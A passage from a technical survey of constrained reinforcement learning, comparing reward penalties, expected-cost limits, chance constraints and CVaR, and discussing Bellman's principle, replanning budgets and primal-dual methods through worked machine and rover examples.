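When the limit is above zero, a large penalty can still make the agent meet it, but also makes the agent too cautious. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a penalty above which every optimal policy of its modified MDP meets the limit on expected cost. As the penalty goes to infinity, the problem becomes one where no run may exceed the limit. For the machine, any penalty above 11 makes the agent forgo the 1.1 units of value that the limit would have allowed. If every available policy carries some risk, a very large penalty makes the agent minimise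 that risk and ignore the task.

### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting when a problem includes constraints on value, because adding the rewards together with fixed weights is not enough.

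In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which goals a reward can express. They represent a goal as preferences between lotteries over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over time. They show that constrained objectives can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

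The machine illustrates both violations. With d = 0.1, the designer prefers "always slow" to "always fast", because "always fast" exceeds the limit. Independence requires the same preference when each option has a 29% chance and "always slow" happens otherwise. But the lottery containing "always fast" has a failure cost of 0.1, which is within the limit, and it is worth 11.1 instead of 10, so the preference reverses. Continuity requires some mixture of the best feasible policy and "always fast" to be exactly as good as "always slow", but none is, because any added chance of "always fast" exceeds the limit.

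A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this is a fault in the constraint. If a breakdown costs the owner 20 in repairs and injuries, on top of lost earnings, "always slow" is worth 10 and the mixture only 11.1 − 2 = 9.1. If a breakdown costs 5, "always fast" is worth 12.1 and the mixture 10.6. The mixture ties with the best alternative when the cost is exactly 11, and does worse at any other cost. For an owner who knows the true cost, a penalty is therefore sufficient, and adding the limit can only make the result worse.

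The reply assumes that there is a true cost and that the designer can state it. If a regulator limits crashes, for example, the designer must obey the limit whatever they think a crash costs, so their actual task is constrained. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on one scale. The problem also extends beyond constraints. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single reward based on the current state and action cannot express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks.

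### A price for catastrophe or a tolerated probability

A penalty requires the designer to decide how much reward would offset a catastrophe, such as how many delivered parcels would offset a death. A limit requires the designer to choose a tolerated probability, which people can compare with accident records and existing standards. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that limits also help with accountability. A stated limit is either met or not, and anyone can see when a company relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

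Ramirez and colleagues also show how laborious it is to hit a target with a fixed penalty. In one experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. A method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty, and they consider penalties appropriate for preferences that the designer is willing to trade off.

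A drawback of limits is that they imply prices the designer may never have looked at. Suppose a second machine has the same limit of 0.1 but earns 6 at its fast speed. Its implied price of failure is 91, compared with 11 for the first machine. Moving 0.01 of the allowance from the first machine to the second would lose 0.11 and gain 0.91, while the total expected failure cost would stay the same. Optimizing with a common price, or with one limit for both machines together, would make this improvement automatically.

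Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, object to fixed limits on failure probability for a similar reason. They imagine an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. With a low limit, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even if the best samples are beside them, and with a high limit it goes close to obstacles for samples that are barely better. They instead let the designer specify a curve that gives the largest acceptable failure probability for each level of expected reward.

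A fixed limit on risk can also make free information look harmful, as Blau showed in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. For example, suppose a rover can take a quick route worth 10 or a slow one worth 5. There is a 1% chance that the ground is soft, in which case the quick route strands the rover after it has collected its reward. Under a 1% limit on the chance of getting stranded, the rover takes the quick route and expects 10. If a free survey reveals the ground beforehand, and the limit must still hold once the result is known, the rover has to take the slow route on soft ground and expects only 9.95. With a penalty of 100 for getting stranded instead of a limit, the same survey raises the expected total from 9 to 9.95. The results differ because the limit does not penalize any risk up to 1%.

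### Adjusting the price while learning

Primal-dual methods search for the policy and the price together. They alternate between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [ C(π) − d ])

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. The method can estimate C(π) from sample runs, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities, and most constrained training of neural networks builds on it.

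Suppose the planner starts at λ = 0 with η = 1 and finds the exact best policy for the machine in every round. It chooses "always fast" for 45 rounds, and λ rises by about 0.245 per round until it passes 11. The planner then switches to "always slow", and λ falls by 0.1 per round. After one to three rounds, λ drops below 11 and the planner switches back. It keeps switching forever because neither policy has a failure cost of exactly 0.1.

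The average does converge, because the multiplier's rises and falls can balance only if the planner chooses "always fast" in 29% of the rounds, the share in the optimal mixture. Since the multiplier adds up all past deviations from the limit, the average failure cost after K rounds exceeds the limit by about 11/K, or 0.01 after 1,100 rounds. But someone who stops the procedure and keeps only the latest policy may end up with "always fast".

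Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in their monitoring task. They keep updating the multipliers while the agent is at work, so that the multipliers record how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement on average over time, with a reward close to the optimum. This suits monitoring, where the agent can make up for lost time, but later performance cannot offset an irreversible failure. For such failures the average has to be over runs, for example by choosing one of the past policies at random before each run. With neural networks, that would mean storing every past policy, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical.

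Other remedies try to make the policy itself converge. Szepesvári recommends changing the policy by small gradient steps and updating the multiplier much faster. In his one-state simulation this converged, although slowly and with oscillations. Updating the policy faster than the multiplier, as he found nearly all papers with two update speeds do, left the policy swinging between its extremes. Ramirez and colleagues instead damp the multiplier updates, which made the method converge when tested on a small problem that no fixed penalty could solve.

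An average that converges to the limit may still be slightly above it at any finite time. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) have the algorithm aim for a slightly stricter limit to avoid this. Given a simulator that can sample any action in any state, their final policy meets the real limit, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted loss of reward. The best earlier violation-free method they compare with required about 1/ε⁵ samples, but did not need such a simulator. For the machine, aiming for 0.09 instead of 0.1 would reduce the value by 0.11.

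## Why the best constrained plan may not look best halfway through

In an ordinary MDP, an agent following an optimal plan can replan from any state it reaches and find that the rest of its plan is still optimal. In a constrained MDP, the agent may find that the rest of its plan now seems to give up reward needlessly or to be far too dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether it should then change course, and the choice affects how much risk the agent takes.

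### Bellman's principle and Haviv's counterexample

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, whatever the first state and the first decision are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that results. For an ordinary discounted MDP, this gives an equation for the best attainable value:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

A planner can therefore choose the best action in a state as soon as it knows the values of the states that may follow.

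Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, restate his example with failure probabilities. In a rover version of the example, the rover has a 0.5 probability of ending up on a rough track, where it fails with probability 0.2. Otherwise it reaches a fork and must choose between a long road, which uses 20 units of fuel and has a failure probability of 0.05, and a short road, which uses 10 units and has a failure probability of 0.1. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.125.

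| Choice at the fork | Failure probability from the start | Failure probability from the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Long road (20 units) | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Short road (10 units) | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.1 |

When the rover plans from the start, it can meet the limit of 0.125 only by always taking the long road, since taking the short one even occasionally would exceed it. If the rover plans again at the fork with the same limit, both roads are allowed and the short one does better on the objective.

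Suppose 1,000 rovers set out. About 500 end up on the rough track, and 100 of those fail. Of the 500 that reach the fork, 25 fail if they take the long road and 50 if they take the short one, so 125 or 150 fail in total. A designer who wants at most 125 failures per 1,000 missions needs every rover at the fork to take the long road. Someone responsible for only one of those rovers could object that its risk of failing on the short road is just 10%, and that it is wasting fuel to make up for failures on a track it can no longer reach.

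A fixed penalty for failure avoids the conflict. The short road saves 10 units of fuel and adds 0.05 to the failure probability, so the break-even penalty is 200 units of fuel per failure. The long road is better if the penalty is higher than that, and the short road if it is lower, both from the start and from the fork. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove a general version of this. If a Lagrange multiplier and a policy satisfy their optimality conditions at the start, the same multiplier satisfies the matching Bellman equation in every state the policy can reach, although the original limit does not carry over to those states.

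### Carrying a changed limit forward

Chong and colleagues therefore change the limit along the way. If the agent reaches a state with probability p, the limit there becomes

(d − (1 − p) × average risk on the other branches) / p

For the fork, the new limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05. They describe the missing 0.075 as already spent. This limit allows only the long road, so the original plan is optimal again.

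The same formula can make a limit so loose that it has no effect, as a lottery example shows. A winner can squander the money or save it, a loser can buy a yacht or save, and the limit applies to the overall chance of going broke. In the version in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015), the chance of winning is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3. Winners who squander are certain to go broke, and losers who save go broke with probability 0.2. If the losers save, the winners' limit is (0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 1.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this limit doesn't constrain the winners, and the best plan is for them to squander everything.

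Limits set only at the start have a serious weakness when failures are catastrophic. If the rest of the plan is safe, a 1% limit on the probability of failure allows the agent to make failure certain in any one situation that arises less than 1% of the time.

Chow and Pavone build the changing limit into the planning problem by making the remaining risk allowance b part of the state. For an expected failure cost c and no discounting, their equation becomes

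V(s, b) = max over a and b′ of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′(s′)) ]

subject to c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b

Here b′(s′) is the allowance the planner assigns to each possible next state. Allowances can differ between branches as long as their average, plus the risk of the current action, stays within b. The rover's planner would assign 0.2 to the rough track and 0.05 to the fork. Bellman's principle holds again because the state now includes the allowance.

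This does not solve the lottery problem, although Chow and Pavone report that it does. They calculate that the best plan is to save in both cases, for an average enjoyment of 12. But their equation also allows the planner to assign 1 to winners and 0.2 to losers, which averages 0.28, within the limit. Winners then squander and get an enjoyment of 50, while losers save and get 10, for an average of 14. The plan is now consistent over time, but it still ruins every winner.

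Tracking a budget also makes the problem larger. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated constraint violation to the state to help an agent learn an unfamiliar environment efficiently. For a run of 10,000 steps, their grid has about 4 million values for this extra variable. Their guarantee covers only the total violation over a long run, so it does not suit irreversible failures. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) also adds a budget to the state, for problems with uncertain transition probabilities, and notes that the amount of computation depends on the size of the enlarged state space.

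An agent that has to respect a budget exactly needs some memory of the past. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-step example in which one action uses none of the budget, another uses all of it, and both lead to the same state. A risky action in that state is acceptable after the first action but not after the second, so no rule based only on the current state can be right in both cases.

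### Limits on every run

Haviv preferred sample-path constraints, which a run must satisfy with probability 1. In his original example, a system on the first branch spends 20% of its time in bad states forever, above the limit of 12.5%. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared such constraints with limits on the average over runs. They found that the two agree for some classes of MDP but allow different policies in many others.

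A policy that meets a sample-path constraint from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, so replanning partway through does not conflict with the original plan. In the lottery, winners may no longer squander their money on the grounds that winning is rare. But in Haviv's example no policy is feasible, because half of all runs enter the first branch and exceed the limit whatever the agent does. Haviv acknowledged this, as Chong and colleagues note, but offered no solution.

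Sample-path constraints are also a poor fit for one-off failures. A rover that fails permanently spends 100% of its remaining time in a failure state, so any limit below 100% rules out every policy with a positive failure probability, even if the designer would tolerate a 1% risk.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise for agents that cannot observe their state exactly. In its example, a rover approaches a tunnel that may be full of rocks and gets a sensor reading that is equally likely to be good or bad. The expected wheel damage from crossing is 2 after a good reading and 8 after a bad one, so the average is 5, which is exactly the limit. The optimal constrained plan crosses in both cases, even though a safer tunnel is available after a bad reading, a behavior the paper calls "stochastic self-destruction".

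Their remedy is to require that the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the limit after every history the agent may experience. The rover then cannot use the low damage expected after good readings to justify crossing after bad ones. Bellman's principle holds once the state includes the remaining allowance, and if any policy meets the requirement, at least one optimal policy never randomises. In Haviv's example, however, no policy meets the requirement, because the expected cost on the rough track is 0.2 whatever the rover chose earlier.

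The rule also depends on when the designer counts the cost of a failure, although this timing makes no difference in an ordinary CMDP. The machine has a 0.05 chance of breaking on each fast step. With a limit of 0.1 and no discounting, the rule allows two fast steps if each costs 0.05. If the cost is instead 1 at the moment of a breakdown, the rule allows none, because every history that includes a breakdown exceeds the limit.

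### Limits in every state

Misra and colleagues reject a changing limit because they think a safety guarantee should not depend on past outcomes. They give each state its own Lagrange multiplier and treat the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who sets the multipliers. At the fork, both roads are under 0.125, so the opponent gains nothing from a positive multiplier and the agent takes the short road.

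This solution breaks the original limit. Misra and colleagues themselves calculate that the short road's failure probability from the start is 0.15. But when they solve the game for the starting state, they compare only the rough track's 0.1 with the limit and leave out the short road's 0.05. With the full 0.15, the opponent could raise the starting state's multiplier without bound, which would rule out the short road. The long road is therefore the only choice at the fork that meets the limit in both the starting state and the fork. Their method restores Bellman's principle only by no longer enforcing the limit at the start.

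Chong and colleagues end with a similar proposal but acknowledge that it changes the constraint. They argue that limits should apply only to the consequences of decisions. The rover at the fork can't affect what happens on the rough track, so they would limit only the risk of the two roads. The rover then takes the short road, and the overall risk is again 0.15. Their proposal makes most sense when the original limit can't be met. If the rough track's failure probability were 0.3, the track alone would contribute 0.15 to the overall risk, and the carried-forward limit at the fork would be −0.05. A designer would still want to know which road to take, and could use a separate limit for the fork to decide.

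Gan and Mandal let the designer set a limit for each state and require a single policy to stay within it after every history that reaches that state. If the limit is 0.125 at the start and at the fork, and 0.2 on the rough track, the rover must take the long road. A designer who prefers the short road has to raise the starting limit to 0.15, which makes the extra risk explicit.

A small example shows why memory can help under such limits. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where an action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. The best policy takes the action only after starting in the second state. A policy that ignores the starting state must never take the action, so it earns nothing.

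In this setting, finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds a policy with memory in polynomial time, although the policy may exceed each limit by a small amount that the designer chooses. The policy keeps a target for future reward and future cost rather than the whole history, and after each step it replaces this target with a new one for the state it has reached.

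### Replanning with a fresh limit

Many controllers recompute their plans at every step, because their models are approximate or the full problem is too large to solve at once. If each new plan gets a fresh failure limit, the total risk can far exceed the original limit. With an undiscounted limit of 10%, the machine can run fast for two steps and must then run slowly forever. A controller that replans after each step with a fresh 10% limit is always at the first step of such a plan, so it always runs fast. It breaks the machine with probability 40% within 10 steps and with certainty in the long run, even though every plan it made was within the limit.

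Forgetting the result of a coin toss can have a similar effect. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can wait safely or keep trying to reach a goal. Suppose an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, and the failure limit is 0.09. The best policy tosses a weighted coin once, then commits to trying with probability 0.9 or to waiting forever with probability 0.1, which gives a success probability of 0.81. If a waiting agent plans again with a fresh limit, it tosses the coin again. It will eventually try, so its failure probability rises to 0.1, above the limit.

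Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a rule that prevents this accumulation. Each new plan must be at least as safe, from the current state onwards, as the rest of the old plan would have been. After the machine survives its first fast step, the old plan has a remaining risk of 5%, so the new plan may include only one more fast step. Wang and Gros prove that an agent following this rule keeps its original guarantee for the whole mission. They also let a designer start with a safer plan than necessary and give up a little of the safety margin at each replanning.

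The rule works because the remaining chance of success under a fixed plan stays the same on average, though it changes within each run. Haviv's rover starts with a success probability of 0.875, which becomes 0.8 on the rough track or 0.95 at the fork. If the rover gets a fresh limit at the fork and takes the short road, its success probability there falls to 0.9, and the probability on the rough track does not rise to compensate.

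*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, such as a building's heating. Its guarantee limits the chance of a violation at each moment, so the chance of at least one violation over a whole mission can be much larger. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer also replans repeatedly, which raises the question of whether its safety level holds over a whole mission.

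Carrying the remaining budget forward is not always enough if each new plan can still balance good outcomes against bad ones. Ho and colleagues tested a standard constrained planner that made one plan, the same planner with an updated budget at every step, and their own method. They counted a violation whenever the remaining budget fell below zero:

| Problem | One plan: violations, reward | Replanning: violations, reward | Ho and colleagues: violations, reward |
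|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnel example | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Larger tunnel problem | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |
| Small rock-sampling problem | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Large rock-sampling problem | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |

In the simplified tunnel example, the replanning rover approaches the dangerous tunnel because its first plan is to cross regardless of the sensor reading. After a bad reading, it replans and takes the other tunnel, earning less than if it had gone there directly. Ho and colleagues' planner takes the safer tunnel from the start because it accounts in advance for the ban on crossing after a bad reading. In the large rock-sampling problem, avoiding all violations reduced the reward by about 40% compared with the replanning agent.

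## Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

When a space agency accepts a 1% risk of losing a rover, it usually means 1% over the whole mission. A chance constraint expresses such a limit by requiring the agent to stay out of unsafe states for a whole run with at least a given probability:

Pr( s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all safe ) ≥ 1 − d

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) uses this form of chance constraint for robots that have to avoid collisions. If the only unsafe state is an absorbing failure, the chance constraint is the same as a limit on expected undiscounted failure cost. In other problems the two constraints can differ.

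### Limits on single steps

Many planners limit the risk at each step instead, because that is easier to check. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of being inside a no-fly zone at each of 100 steps. The chance that it is ever inside could be as low as 1%, if a rare gust at the start carries it in for the whole flight. If the steps are independent, the chance is about 63%. If every flight spends exactly one step inside the zone, and each step is equally likely to be the one, the chance is 100%.

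The probability of a violation at one or more steps is never more than the sum of the per-step probabilities (the union bound). A planner can therefore meet the chance constraint by dividing the limit d among the steps and keeping each step's probability within its share.

How the planner divides d makes a large difference to the reward. The machine from the earlier examples has a 5% chance of breaking on each fast step. Suppose its chance of breaking within 1,000 steps must be at most 10%. Dividing this risk equally allows 0.01% per step, so the machine can run fast only 0.2% of the time. This policy is worth 10.01, barely more than the 10 for always running slow. Running fast twice and then slow forever is worth 11.02, with almost the same chance of breaking (9.75%, compared with 9.5% for the equal division).

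The failure probability of 9.75% is slightly below 0.05 + 0.05 because the second fast step can break the machine only if the first did not. At the start, the chance of breaking on the second step is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The machine can break only once, so the probabilities of breaking at each step add up to exactly the failure probability. Adding the probabilities of *being* broken at each step would be a mistake because it counts the same breakdown again at every later step. For this policy, that sum over 1,000 steps is about 97, which is useless as a bound because a probability can never exceed 1.

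### Violations that can happen again

A delivery robot can bump into people many times in one round. Suppose one policy causes a single bump in 10% of rounds, another causes 50 bumps in 1% of rounds, and neither causes any in the rest. The first policy averages 0.1 bumps per round and the second averages 0.5, so a limit of 0.1 on expected bumps allows only the first. A chance constraint that limits the probability of any bump in a round to 1% allows only the second.

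The expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation. Limiting the expected number to d therefore enforces the chance constraint, but it excludes some policies that also meet that constraint. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that constraining a suitable cost can imply a chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

A planner can make the expected total cost equal the probability of at least one violation by adding one bit to the state, which records whether a violation has happened, and assigning a cost of 1 only to the first violation. This at most doubles the number of states, and the linear program for constrained MDPs still works.

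Geibel and Wysotzki achieve the same thing by ending the run at the first violation. They control a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The outflow should stay close to a target rate, and there must be a given probability that the tank's level and the concentrations all stay within fixed ranges at every step. After a violation, they give the controller the best possible score for the remaining steps, because further violations cannot affect the chance constraint.

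Chance constraints have a weakness. Once a run contains one violation, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid a second. This doesn't matter if the first violation destroys the machine, but it does matter if a robot bumps into one person and keeps operating around others.

### Limiting the risk of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki ask for the risk of ever entering an error state to stay under the limit from every state the designer cares about, which protects an agent that starts in a bad position. Their learning algorithm maximises

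ξ × value − risk

and starts with ξ = 0. That gives the safest policy and shows whether the limit is achievable at all. The algorithm then raises ξ until the risk in some state crosses the limit.

They tested the algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, where the 11 squares along two edges are error states. One goal is next to these edges and the other is in the far corner. Each move has a 0.21 chance of going in a wrong direction, and the risk limit is 0.13. The safest policy keeps all 25 non-error squares within the limit and has an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value, 0.46, exceeds the limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that keeps every non-error square within the limit.

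If value and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for failure. The algorithm therefore searches through fixed penalties, and it can miss the best constrained policy for the same reasons that any fixed penalty can. Geibel and Wysotzki call the algorithm heuristic.

The grid also shows that the variance of the reward is a poor measure of danger. A policy that headed straight for the error states had no higher variance than one that headed straight for the goals. Planning for the worst case does not help here either, because every policy has the same worst case.

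### Why the remaining allowance belongs in the state

The machine's failure probability equals 0.05 times its expected number of fast steps. Limiting this probability to 10% over the machine's lifetime therefore allows two fast steps on average. Because the reward is discounted, the machine should take them as early as possible. Running fast on the first two steps contributes 1.95 expected fast steps, and running fast on the third with probability 5.5% contributes the remaining 0.05. The possible third fast step raises the value from 11.02 to 11.04, the most any policy can achieve under the limit.

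To stop in time, the agent needs the number of fast steps left in its state. Without the small extra gamble on the third step, the values are:

| Fast steps left | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | 10 |
| 1 | Fast | 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 10.55 |
| 2 | Fast | 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10.55 = 11.02 |

Each row depends only on the value in the row above. For this machine, a clock would work as well as a count. But if urgent orders arrived at random and running fast was worthwhile only when one arrived, a clock would not show how much of the allowance was left.

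The feed tank problem gives another reason to include the past in the state. In one version, the controller receives the time but no measurements of the tank. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the tank is more likely to overflow if the outflow has been kept at zero, so they add all past actions to the state.

### Budgets that no run may exceed

An almost-sure constraint, like Haviv's sample-path constraints, must hold with probability 1. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply this to a budget d for the total discounted cost of a run. Costs are never negative, so a run that has exceeded its budget cannot get back under it. They therefore track the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes after each step according to

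z′ = (z − cost) / γ

Dividing by γ puts the remaining budget on the same scale as the next step's costs. Without discounting, the rule just subtracts each cost from the budget.

The agent then solves an ordinary MDP whose state includes z, with an infinite penalty once z is negative. In practice, the penalty is a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n the Bellman equation holds and the best policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those under the infinite penalty.

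A budget can also enforce a chance constraint if the designer counts each action's risk against it. If each fast step has a 0.05 risk of failure, a budget of 0.1 allows the machine two fast steps, and the union bound guarantees a failure probability of at most 10%. The bound is looser for larger budgets. A budget of 0.5 allows ten fast steps, which carry a true risk of 40%, although thirteen would still keep the risk under 50%.

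The experiments support putting the budget in the state. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, an agent balancing a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. On a simpler task where every run started in nearly the same position, removing the budget from the state made little difference, because the budget at any given time was similar across runs. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also follow a budget chosen after training.

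The probability-1 guarantee does not extend to learned policies, however. On the simpler task, none of the 500 test runs (100 for each of five trained policies) exceeded the budget, but 500 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 0.6%. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses this by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds.

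### The case for a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that positive cost limits make no sense for true catastrophes, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also object that designers end up treating the limit as a setting to tune. A common benchmark, for example, uses a limit of 25.

Setting the limit to zero removes most of the difficulties described so far. When costs are non-negative, their expected total can be zero only if the total is zero with probability 1. It therefore no longer matters whether the designer counts violations or runs that contain a violation, or whether the costs are discounted.

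However, a zero limit is often impossible to meet. Geibel and Wysotzki consider it generally impossible to avoid error states completely, and a rover on real ground always has some chance of getting stuck. In any finite MDP, Wagner and colleagues' idealised algorithm still converges to the lowest achievable expected cost, and then to the best reward among the policies that achieve it. It does so because each update needs to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in cost. But if the safest policy has a failure probability of 0.001%, the algorithm must choose it even when a policy with 0.002% would do the task far better. A designer who would accept the extra risk for better performance needs a positive limit.

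A learner also cannot confirm from samples that a probability is exactly zero. After 1,000 safe trials of an action, the chance of failure could still be 0.3%. Yu and colleagues describe work on learning the smallest budget an agent needs for an almost-sure guarantee. This work has to assume that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability, which rules out dangers too rare to show up in the data. They also report that McMahan and Zhu (2024) found hardness results for constraints that must hold at every step with probability 1, so these problems can be difficult to solve even with a known model.

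### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint ignores how bad a violation is. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this by averaging the loss over the worst stated fraction α of outcomes. Banking regulators use it to set capital requirements. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute it for a random loss Z without sorting the outcomes:

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] / α }

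Conventions differ between authors. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses α for the confidence level, so it divides by 1 − α.

For example, suppose a robot's repair bill for a run is 0 with probability 90%, 10 with probability 6%, 50 with probability 3% and 200 with probability 1%. The average is 4.1. The worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 200, the 3% that cost 50 and another 1% that cost 10, so their average is (2 + 1.5 + 0.1) / 0.05 = 72. The formula gives the same answer:

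| ν | ν + E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] / 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 50 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 |

The best ν is 10, the loss at which the worst 5% begins. This threshold is the value at risk (VaR), and a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. CVaR is the average loss beyond the VaR only for continuous distributions, although many texts describe it that way without this condition. Here, losses of at least 10 average 41, and losses above 10 average 87.5.

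CVaR is also the highest average loss that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.05, the largest allowed factor is 20. The opponent raises the probability of the 200 loss from 1% to 20% and that of the 50 loss from 3% to 60%, and puts the remaining 20% on the loss of 10. The average loss is 40 + 30 + 2 = 72. A limit on CVaR therefore gives some protection against a model that underestimates the probability of rare losses.

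### One catastrophe or losses of many sizes

Suppose the only possible loss is a catastrophe, which counts as 1 and has probability p. For ν between 0 and 1, the expression to minimise is

ν + p(1 − ν)/α = p/α + ν(1 − p/α)

If p is below α, this increases with ν, so the minimum is p/α, at ν = 0. If p is above α, it decreases, and the minimum is 1, at ν = 1. Therefore

CVaR = min(1, p/α)

For a single all-or-nothing catastrophe, CVaR only rescales the failure probability, so replacing a chance constraint with the corresponding CVaR limit adds no caution. With α = 0.05, for example, a CVaR limit of 0.2 is equivalent to a 1% chance constraint.

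Minimising CVaR can even be worse than minimising the failure probability p, because CVaR stays at 1 once p exceeds the tail fraction α. If the safest policy has a 6% chance of failure, its CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is the same as that of a policy that is certain to fail.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is useful when losses vary in size. Two routes might each have a 1% chance of damage, with a loss of 60 on one and 6,000 on the other. A chance constraint treats them alike, but their CVaRs over the worst 1% of outcomes are 60 and 6,000. A limit on average loss distinguishes them but still allows very bad outcomes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show that a limit on average cost guarantees only that the CVaR is at most the limit divided by α, the fraction of runs counted as worst. With an average cost limit of 25, the worst 5% of runs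 could average 500 if the other runs had zero cost.

CVaR also handles combined risks better than VaR. Suppose two independent machines each have a 4% chance of a loss of 100. Each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level, since a loss is rarer than that. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. A company could therefore approve each machine separately and still exceed its limit for the fleet. The CVaR is 80 for each machine and about 103 for the pair. The CVaR of a combined loss is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, so limiting each machine's CVaR also limits the fleet's.

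CVaR is harder to estimate than an average because few runs fall in the tail. Keswani and colleagues bound the error in an estimated CVaR by δ/√α, where δ is the typical error in the learned distribution of costs. For the worst 1% of runs (α = 0.01), the bound is ten times δ.

A CVaR limit also doesn't cap the loss of any single run. Sootla and colleagues used one to approximate their almost-sure budget and found that a significant number of runs still exceeded the budget.

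### Planning with the running cost

The linear program for constrained MDPs cannot constrain the CVaR of a total cost, because CVaR depends on how the total varies between runs and occupancy measures determine only its average.

Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, keep the linear program by constraining individual steps instead. They limit the average amount by which the reward falls short of a level η, for every η in a range. The shortfall at one step depends only on that step's state and action, so its long-run average is linear in the occupancies. This suits an investor who wants to avoid bad months, but it is less suitable when the environment contains traps, because a policy that has a bad step 1% of the time can have the same average shortfall as one that leaves 1% of runs permanently in a bad state.

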